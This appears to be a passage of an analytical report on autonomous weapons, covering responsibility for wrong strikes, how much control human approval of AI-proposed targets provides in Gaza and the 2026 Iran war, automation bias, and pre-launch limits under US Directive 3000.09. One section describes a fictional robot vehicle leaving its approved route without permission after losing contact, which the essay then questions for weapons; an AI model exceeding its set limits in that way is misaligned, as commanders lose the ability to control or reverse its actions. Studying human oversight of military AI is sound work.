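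Horowitz gives the usual reply, that the commander accepted the risk and is responsible for the decision to launch the weapon. Wood argues that a weapon's behaviour is predictable enough to trace back to that decision, so a bad result means somebody chose the wrong weapon for the task. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly hold that someone who approves an imprecise weapon for use in a city personally breaks the law if excessive harm was reasonably likely.

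The strength of this reply depends on what the commander knew. Suppose tests showed that the software mistakes 2 per cent of trucks for launchers, and staff knew that the weapons would encounter 1,000 trucks. A commander who launched anyway should have expected about 20 false matches and could hardly call the resulting strikes an accident. If the tests had instead shown an error rate of 0.1 per cent, but unfamiliar terrain raised it to 2 per cent, the commander would have expected about one false match rather than 20 and could more plausibly call the strikes an accident.

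Courts would judge the second commander on the information reasonably available at the time, a principle that goes back to a war crimes trial after the Second World War. The commander might well be blameless, unless it should have been obvious that the tests did not cover such terrain. Attention would then turn to the people who tested the weapon and approved it for service. Cherry and Johnson note that the Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and that US policy also requires realistic testing of autonomous ones. If the people who tested and approved the weapon were also careful, there may be nobody to punish.

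Human crews can produce the same outcome. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional, so a crew that makes a careless mistake can violate Article 57 without committing a war crime. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation. Some killings by autonomous weapons also leave no gap in responsibility. If Ukrainian experts are right that Russian operators chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, investigators can ask those operators why, whatever the software did in the last few seconds.

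The gap is therefore narrower than critics suggest, but it is widest at level 4, where the commander may not have known that the weapon would attack air defences. A prosecutor could still argue that launching such an unpredictable weapon was reckless, and that argument would be stronger the less predictable the weapon was. But the charge would concern the launch, and no person would have to explain why those air defences became a target.

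## How much control human approval provides

Letting a weapon add its own targets removes only the control that people actually exercise, which may be far less than a force's rules describe. If an officer approves almost everything that software proposes, removing the officer's approval sacrifices very little control. Most objections to letting a weapon add targets are based on a comparison with a person who examines each target and can refuse it, so they may overstate the loss.

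One way to measure how much control human approval provides is the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, the measure is the share of those 100 that reviewers reject.

| Share of wrong entries caught | Wrong targets attacked with approval | Extra wrong targets attacked without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 |

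No military has published its own figure for the first column. The best-known evidence comes from Gaza and the 2026 war on Iran, where people approved targets that software had helped find or prepare.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used a program called the Gospel mainly to propose target sites, such as tunnels and rocket launchers. Another program, Lavender, scores people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people to describe how staff used both programs.

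Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel, an AI system, produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, though nobody has said how many of those the software proposed.

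Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. In the first weeks, about 300 soldiers ran the target centre around the clock, and vetting one recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. For people Lavender had flagged, the military reduced the requirement from two pieces of human intelligence to one. One soldier told the Post that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Senior commanders also did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

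The most damaging figures come from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report for +972 Magazine. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), an intelligence source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the unnamed sources' claims. One of the Post's sources also said that at times the only check was whether the target was male, which supports the account of minimal checking, though not the 20-second figure.

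The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies or predicts who is a militant, and that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF says analysts must examine every target independently and each strike gets its own assessment of civilian harm. It told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

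The denial that software predicts anything is hard to reconcile with the Post's reporting. Three people described the scoring to the newspaper, and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address could raise a score. Much of the rest of the reply is about what the rules require, while the soldiers described what people did, so both accounts could be accurate.

If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch the women among them, but not the men who had only a loose connection to a militant. This kind of approval probably belongs near the top row of the table.

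The short reviews were also a choice. At 20 seconds each, 100 analysts could review 37,000 names in about two hours. At an hour each, they would need about 46 eight-hour days. That is a long time in a war, but this one had lasted 14 months when the Post published its findings.

### Maven and the minutes per target

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

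Staff planned these strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data in one display, suggests targets and helps rank them. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

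If a force has 1,000 targets to review in a day, a single team working around the clock has 1.4 minutes for each, and ten teams have 14 minutes. If every target needed five hours, the longest review reported in Gaza, the force would need about 208 teams. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks the time for review is so short that mistakes are inevitable.

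The division assumes that all reviewing happened on the day of the strikes, which is too pessimistic for targets that staff already knew about. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Central Command keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would normally look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Ten teams with 48 hours would have 29 minutes per target, but even that would not help if the target's file was wrong.

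### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military. Staff loaded it into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

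People had further chances to stop the strike. CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and did so for "expediency". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, which Article 57 requires.

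There are two accounts of AI's role in the school strike. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, blamed the people who built the target list and missed the changes in the imagery. They thought software might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images or by searching the internet, where the school had a website. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center, the company behind the Bakhmut test, had no inside knowledge of the strike, but he told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly flown to coordinates that somebody supplied (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026).

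Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting shows that software decided to attack a school. But staff who believe that a program checks the age of the intelligence have less reason to check it themselves. Both Bloomberg's and Albergotti's sources are anonymous, but Bloomberg's deserve more weight on this point because they took part in the investigation.

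The Pentagon's findings could settle more of this, but O'Connor reports that it had not released them by 26 November 2026. The investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the document until at least after the 3 November elections.

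### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Most experiments on it have had small samples, and few have involved military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

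Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

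Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Half of the advice was wrong by design, so it should have differed from participants' own answers about half the time. If they switched only when the advice differed, they did so in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

When the advice came from an AI, people with the least experience of the technology switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. The second conclusion is less certain because the 16 per cent figure depends on relatively few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the experience index, which runs to 1.

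The study measures how often people changed their answers, not how often the advice misled them. Switching was often sensible, because participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice better.

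Members of the public looking at pictures in a survey may not behave like trained officers who know that a mistake could kill somebody. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The problem could be worse in war, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list sees the software's label first and may never form a separate opinion.

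Trained crews have also relied too heavily on automation in real accidents. When American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, the causes included faulty automated tracking and identification and, according to Horowitz and Kahn, an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air defence incidents alongside accidents with Tesla cars and with Boeing and Airbus aircraft. Its case studies show that over-reliance can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, but they do not measure how often this happens. Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less common as people gain experience with AI.

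### Removing approval or strengthening it

A supporter of autonomous weapons could conclude from Gaza that removing human approval would do little harm. Some critics of these weapons make points that support this conclusion. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that when software preselects targets at high speed, people lack the time and understanding to exercise moral judgement, even if someone still has to click. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly identifies people's over-reliance on machines, rather than autonomy itself, as the main danger. If approval involves no real judgement, a weapon that operates without it is faster and hardly worse. In the top row of the table, removing approval adds only two wrong attacks per 1,000 targets.

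But that row describes how one force organised its reviews, not a fixed limit on what people can do. The same target centre in Israel spent three minutes on some recommendations and five hours on others, and the military itself lowered the centre's standards.

The value of a quick look also depends on what the reviewer has to judge. A reviewer cannot establish in twenty seconds whether a man belongs to an armed group, but may be able to see that a supposed missile launcher is a truck carrying pipes. Weapons that search for launchers could also produce a far higher share of wrong entries than Lavender reportedly did. In the earlier example of a district with 1,000 trucks, 68 per cent of the entries were wrong, so a reviewer who caught half of the errors would prevent 340 wrong attacks for every 1,000 entries. The reports from Gaza are therefore weak evidence that approval would be worthless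 for the fourth launcher, provided the weapon can send a clear picture.

Strengthening approval is the better response when there is time. Kahn and colleagues think that training, design and better procedures can reduce automation bias. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the software's label, and could always see where a recommendation came from. A force could also add entries it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch, to find out which row of the table applies to it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians.

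Longer human review can require only modest staff time. Spending ten more minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Hegseth's cuts left the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams with fewer than 20 staff. Commanders preparing a surprise attack can start checking fixed targets weeks earlier, so those checks need not delay it.

A longer approval process gives moving targets more time to escape. If launchers stay in place for ten minutes on average, lengthening the whole process from two minutes to seven lowers the chance of catching one from 82 to 50 per cent. A commander would have to weigh those escapes against the wrong attacks that the extra five minutes prevent. When jamming has cut the link, no one can approve or refuse an attack, so any control has to come from limits set before launch.

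### Fresher lists without a weapon that writes them

The strike on the school in Minab is a strong argument for keeping target lists up to date. The school's entry was about nine years out of date, because walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. A weapon that recognised the playground and held fire could have saved the children. It would have been removing a target from the list, which is much easier to defend than adding one.

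Satellite images, a public website and an analyst's note already contained evidence of the school, but it never reached the target list. Finding the school did not require a weapon that could update its own list. Software at headquarters can help get such evidence to the list while people still make the decisions. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. According to NDTV, targeting experts have also suggested automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. NDTV also reports that new US targeting doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI.

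Speed is not a reason to move this work onto the weapon either. A school doesn't move, so staff could have spent another day on the entry without losing the target. A weapon allowed to add targets from the same database could also have added the school.

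## Limits fixed before launch

A commander who cannot approve each target can still decide before launch what a weapon may add to its list, where, for how long and on what evidence. This falls between approving every attack and leaving the choice to the weapon. It amounts to level 2 with written conditions, so its value depends on those conditions.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) calls this "last mile" autonomy and gives the example of long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick one ship out of a group. Golden Horde's preset rules were another version.

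*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, divides human control into three types. People can limit the weapon itself, control its surroundings (for example by keeping civilians out), or supervise it during the attack. Jamming can end supervision, and a force rarely controls who enters a valley behind enemy lines. Human control over a weapon searching for launchers there must therefore come almost entirely from limits on the weapon itself.

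### The limits and their costs

Approving only one model of launcher as the class of target stops the weapon from attacking things the commander never considered, but it also stops it from attacking launchers of any other model. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) accepts that allowing only easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, would answer the most pressing international concerns. But he thinks it would make the weapons much less useful, and would rather have the Pentagon forbid certain targets and let commanders narrow the rest for each mission. That may work as a policy for a whole department, but it would be dangerous as an instruction to a weapon, because the weapon could attack anything that nobody had thought to forbid.

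A smaller area contains fewer lookalikes. In the earlier example of a district with ten launchers and 1,000 trucks, the weapon listed about 20 trucks, and 68 per cent of the entries were wrong. If the commander allows attacks in only a tenth of the district, the weapon encounters about 100 trucks and lists two. But if the launchers are spread as evenly as the trucks, that tenth contains one launcher, and 68 per cent of the entries are still wrong. If the commander uses good intelligence to choose a tenth with six launchers in it, the share falls to 26 per cent, but the weapon can't attack the four launchers outside the boundary.

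A time limit keeps the weapon from acting on an outdated approval. Suppose approvals go out of date at the rate assumed earlier, once every two days on average, and a new launcher comes out of hiding in the area once every six hours.

| Search time | Chance that a new launcher appears | Chance that the approval still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 63% | 88% |
| 24 hours | 98% | 61% |

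A force could avoid this trade-off by launching a new weapon every hour, with the commander deciding afresh before each launch. Covering six hours would then take up to six weapons, unless those that find no target can return for reuse.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a shared fault. If 20 weapons all mistake the same kind of truck for a launcher, a shared cap of three stops them after three wrong strikes. The cap also prevents them from attacking any real launchers they find after the third attack. Weapons that cannot communicate cannot keep a joint count, so each needs its own allowance. With one-shot weapons, the simplest cap is to launch fewer of them.

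The no-strike list protects places that people have mapped, and a commander can add a margin around each. If a search area of 100 square kilometres contains 40 listed sites, and the weapon may not attack within 500 metres of any of them, about 30 per cent of the area is off limits. Enemy crews who notice this may park there. The list also doesn't protect a school that the mapmakers missed, as happened at Minab.

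Requiring more certainty reduces wrong attacks but takes time. If a second look from another direction takes two minutes and launchers stay in place for ten minutes on average, 18 per cent will have left before it is complete. A high confidence score from the software is a poor substitute for a second look, because it measures how well the image fits the software's model, which may not match the world. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

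Deveraux argues that a force about to be overrun can accept less certainty than one planning a strike where civilians may be present. How much certainty to require is a judgement about acceptable harm, so the commander has to make it before launch.

Finally, the order has to specify what the weapon does if its communications link fails. Returning home is safest, but it gives up the whole benefit of delegation under jamming, and an enemy could send every weapon home by switching on a jammer. Letting the weapon continue keeps that benefit, but then no one can correct it. Boulanin and colleagues advise planning for jamming from the start and tightening the other limits to compensate.

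### A sample order and three events

Suppose a force sends three one-shot weapons, A, B and C, to attack the launchers in the valley. The order below is invented, and a real one would be longer.

1. **Purpose:** Stop missile fire on the port. The weapons may not use this purpose to choose targets.
2. **Targets:** The three approved launchers. Weapon C may instead attack one other launcher of the same model.
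3. **Area:** The marked part of the valley, minus a margin for navigation error.
4. **Time:** 02:00 to 03:00.
5. **No-strike list:** No attack within 500 metres of a listed site.
6. **Evidence:** Two matches from different directions, with no house, bus or car within 150 metres.
7. **Lost link:** Continue under clauses 2 to 6 until 03:00, then return.
8. **Anything else:** Hold fire, record what happened and report when the link returns.

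The link fails at 02:05.

Weapon C detects a fourth launcher at 02:20, inside the area and away from any listed site. The second look takes two minutes, so there is an 82 per cent chance that the launcher is still there, compared with 22 per cent after a 15-minute wait for approval. Weapon C adds it to the list and attacks. A cap that works without communication has a drawback, however. If weapon A had found the launcher instead, it would have had to send a message to C, which jamming might have blocked.

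The second launcher, which the commander approved by name, parks 200 metres from a listed school, so clause 5 forbids the attack. The commander might have allowed it, since schools are usually empty at that hour, but displaced families may be sleeping there, and the weapon cannot check. The weapon can keep watching and attack if the launcher drives far enough away before 03:00. Meanwhile, the launcher may fire on the port. If the school had opened last week and was not on the list, only the 150-metre rule would remain, which would not prevent an attack at 200 metres.

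At 02:40 a truck-mounted gun, which is outside the approved class, starts shooting at weapon B. B is allowed to dodge or leave but not to attack, so the force may lose it. Holding fire does more harm if the gun is shooting at friendly troops. The commander could have approved "any vehicle that opens fire", but friendly vehicles fire too, and the weapon would have to identify which side each one is on.

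### Three proposals for such orders

Devitt's "advance control directive" would turn an order like this into a formal document. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before a mission, the commander would simulate possible events with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could judge the machine's decisions at a human pace. The directive would record, among other things, the assumed conditions, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what the machine must log.

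The medical comparison adds a requirement that the sample order lacks, which is that the commander be properly informed. A patient's directive carries less weight if the patient was badly informed, and Devitt applies this to commanders. Suppose staff told a commander that the software classifies 98 per cent of vehicles correctly, but did not mention that two-thirds of the resulting target list would be wrong. On Devitt's account, the commander would not be making a properly informed decision by signing.

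The comparison also shows a weakness of fixing limits in advance, as Devitt acknowledges. Considerable evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation covers every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt replies that a force can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. The first point is sound. The second is both an advantage and a risk, because relatives and doctors at the bedside can interpret a patient's directive, but nobody can do the same for a weapon whose communications are jammed.

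Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They base it on "mission command", in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. The machine acts within the commander's intent, and the commander relies on training, testing and constraints to shape its choices instead of trying to predict each one.

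Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval, which the commander gives afterwards. They present this as the kind of initiative a good subordinate would show.

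They are probably right about an ambulance, since waiting might have killed the soldier. A weapon with the same freedom might attack the truck-mounted gun because it could not reach anyone for approval, which would be level 3. The commander could approve the strike afterwards but could not reverse it. If a weapon may relax a limit when it loses contact, the limit fails in the situation the commander wrote it for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes instead that a chip on the machine check each manoeuvre against the mission plan and block anything outside it, with or without a link.

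Deveraux is more concerned with the organisation around the weapon and proposes four principles:

- **Certification:** The people who plan these missions need specific training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority:** Policy should state which commanders may release which weapons. Battalions or brigades could release the less controversial ones, and higher headquarters those that operate deep in enemy territory.
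- **Restrictions:** Staff should work through a checklist that includes flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets in each phase and the time a weapon may go without human contact.
- **Accountability:** Units should investigate unintended attacks and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

The last principle is valuable because it would let a force correct its limits after mistakes. But this would be hard in one of Deveraux's own scenarios, in which weapons hunt rocket launchers and command posts in set areas. Deveraux expects many of those strikes to go unobserved, and a force cannot investigate a wrong attack that it never discovers.

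### How much is enough

Deveraux holds that people always control these weapons, because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. On this view, a lawful plan by trained staff would provide enough human judgement. But those decisions aren't enough to establish human control. People also designed the drones in the Bakhmut test and chose where to send them, yet according to their maker, nobody limited what they could attack there.

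Boulanin and colleagues also argue that users must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in the particular place where they use it, and that earlier human involvement cannot replace this certainty. They would allow unsupervised attacks on objects only in narrow circumstances, and they expect weapons aimed at people to need supervision or remote control in every case. They worked through fictional missions and found that no single combination of limits suited all of them.

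In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a still stricter approach, in which a person would choose every target by default. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules that set the required human role according to the mission, the place and the weapon's behaviour. Defences against incoming rockets, for example, could fire unless a person vetoed it. Limits on area and time would be enough on their own only if they were so tight that each choice of target could be reliably traced to a person.

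One test case is Britain's Brimstone missile, which could search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator. The autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. This case shows that a military may reject even a small search box, though the decision reflects the rules of one campaign.

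Each proposal would probably lead to a different verdict on the sample order.

| Proposal | Probable verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Devitt | Incomplete | It does not record what the commander knew or rehearsed |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Too rigid | The weapons may not act on the commander's purpose |
| Deveraux | Acceptable | Trained staff set the limits, if the right commander signs |
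| Boulanin and colleagues | Depends on the valley | Civilians may live or travel there |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not enough | No person chose the fourth launcher |

Amoroso and Tamburrini are right that a link is missing between the commander and the fourth launcher. But if the weapon may attack only a distinctive military vehicle, in a nearly empty area, for one hour, the commander has already made most of the decision. Their objection is much stronger in a valley full of trucks.

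### Where written limits fail

Staff write limits for the situations they can imagine. If each flight has a 5 per cent chance of meeting a situation they did not imagine, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 flights is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Clause 8 may therefore be the most important line of the sample order, because it requires the weapon to hold fire when it meets anything unexpected. The clause helps only if the weapon can detect that something is unexpected. If the software mistakes a bus full of families for a launcher, it will treat the bus as an ordinary case under clause 2.

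Limits can be so wide that they amount to full delegation. In another of Deveraux's scenarios, weapons watch a main supply route and may attack if they see three or more vehicles together, or a fuel tanker. An aid convoy would meet that description, as would three families fleeing in their cars. A commander who signed such an order would have set a class, an area and perhaps a time, but still could not say what the weapons would hit. One way to check an order is to ask the commander to describe the worst attack it permits. If the commander would refuse that attack, the limits are too wide.

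Narrow limits remove much of the advantage of speed. Suppose the permitted area contains 60 per cent of the launchers, no-strike circles rule out 30 per cent of those, and 18 per cent of the rest leave before the second look. A weapon out of contact could attack only about 34 per cent of the launchers (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.82), even if it recognised every one. In the earlier example, human approval alone reached 65 per cent with a better link and quicker staff work.

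A force can ask a person whenever the link works and fall back on the written limits when it fails. The fallback raises the total from 65 to 72 per cent if the link works 80 per cent of the time, and from 33 to 53 per cent if it works only 40 per cent of the time. Narrow limits are therefore worth the added risk mainly where jamming is heavy.

### What testing can establish

Testers can check some limits almost completely, while others depend on trust in the software.

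| Limit | What a test can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Area and time | The weapon stops at the boundary and the deadline | How accurate its position is under jamming |
| Number of attacks | Each weapon keeps to its own allowance | Whether several weapons can keep a joint count |
| No-strike list | The weapon refuses to attack listed sites | Whether the list is complete and up to date |
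| Lost link | What the weapon does when testers switch off its radio | How it reacts to a weak or false signal |
| Class and evidence | Error rates in the conditions tested | Error rates anywhere else |
| Acting on the commander's purpose | Its choices in rehearsed situations | Its choices in all others |

The first four limits need little more than a clock, a map, a counter and a radio check, so engineers can keep them separate from the software that recognises targets. A chip like the one in *Law at the Speed of AI* could enforce them even if that software failed. The chip could not enforce the limit on target class in the same way, because it would depend on the recognition software to identify an object as a launcher.

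Boulanin and colleagues warn that complete predictability is impossible because engineers cannot foresee every situation. A cautious commander would therefore rely most on the limits that testers can check. If trucks are spread evenly, halving the search area halves the number that the weapon can mistake for launchers, however good or bad its software is.

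## Government rules on who may change a weapon's targets

Governments decide whether a force may have a weapon, who may later loosen the limits a commander sets for it, and whether the weapon may loosen them itself. In the United States, the main rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. States have been drafting common rules at United Nations talks in Geneva, where France and China have each proposed definitions that depend partly on whether a weapon can change its own task or rules.

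### A lost link under Directive 3000.09

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), limited what semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could attack if their communications link failed or weakened. They were not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. For example, a drone sent to attack three approved launchers could still attack them after losing its link, but could not attack a fourth that it found on the way.

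The US directive in force in 2016 did not ban autonomous weapons, although Hill and Thompson described US policy as forbidding them in their case that year for machines that command themselves. It did not allow a semi-autonomous drone to become autonomous when an enemy jammed it. But a military service could build a drone to attack unlisted launchers if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defended bases and crewed ships against incoming attacks did not need this review, as long as a human supervised them and they did not select people as targets.

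The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), changed several of these rules.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on finishing an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A particular group, such as one tank formation; a model of tank does not count |
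| Substantial change to the intended targets | New tests | New tests and a new senior review |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review, though a separate paragraph still requires one |

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of this policy, called the revisions "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", Breaking Defense reported. That is mostly fair for jammed weapons, because a drone built to start choosing targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 directive requires senior review of weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. But the directive no longer includes an explicit instruction about what a semi-autonomous drone must do when the link fails.

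An approved autonomous weapon also does not have to stop just because its communications link fails, as long as it stays within the limits its commander and operator intended. Under the sample order for the valley, a jammed weapon could keep searching at 02:20 but would have to stop at 03:00.

Horowitz also said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early research or field experiments. A laboratory therefore does not need a senior official's review before it tests a weapon that adds targets to its own list.

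### When a group becomes a class

The new definition of a specific target group matters more for target lists than the missing sentence on jamming. Both versions allow a semi-autonomous weapon to attack such a group once an operator has selected it. Since 2023, however, "any launcher of this model in the valley" has not counted as a specific target group, because it describes a type of target. A weapon given that instruction is classed as autonomous and needs senior review, even though a commander chose the model, the area and the time.

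The definition also closes the loophole in AFRL's labelling of its Golden Horde bombs as semi-autonomous. Planners can no longer avoid the review by calling every launcher in a province one target group.

Some cases remain unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. An operator selected the formation, so the mission began at level 1, but it is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for the individual tanks.

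A tank driving at 20 miles an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 140 square miles after 20 minutes. If the formation had ten tanks and another unit has ten of the same model in that area, half of the tanks there are ones nobody selected. Unless a sensor has followed each tank, the swarm cannot tell them apart and is in effect working at level 2. All 20 tanks may be lawful targets, but the brigade would be using a weapon that had not been through the review for that kind of choice.

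The 2023 directive also restricts later changes. Officials approve an autonomous weapon for particular targets, missions and environments, and a version that differs substantially needs a new review. The directive does not define exactly when a change becomes substantial, but if a weapon were approved to attack launchers, engineers would probably have to go back to the senior officials before letting it attack supply trucks as well. Testers must also show that people can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour, though the same ability would let a force add targets quickly.

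It does not explicitly ban levels 3 and 4. But officials reviewing a level 3 weapon would have to approve it for targets that nobody could list in advance. They must also verify that its way of selecting targets accounts for risks to everything that is not a target, which would be difficult if the weapon could decide that a new kind of object was a target.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on how a force intends to use it. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack. This requirement makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice, but a change of policy could make it autonomous without changing the airframe.

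The directive's general standard requires every weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which also leaves open how much choice is acceptable. The United States has told other governments that it left this phrase flexible on purpose, because the right level varies with the situation.

### The order for a new version

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

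The Pentagon did not publish the new version by the deadline. It was still unpublished in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and apparently in early December as well. The public rules are therefore still those from 2023, and nobody outside the government can say what the update will change. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some changes may stay secret.

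The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests looser reviews. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. If "as needed" includes during the attack, a weapon searching a valley where communications are jammed does not meet this standard, but it might if engineers only have to be able to correct the software before the next flight.

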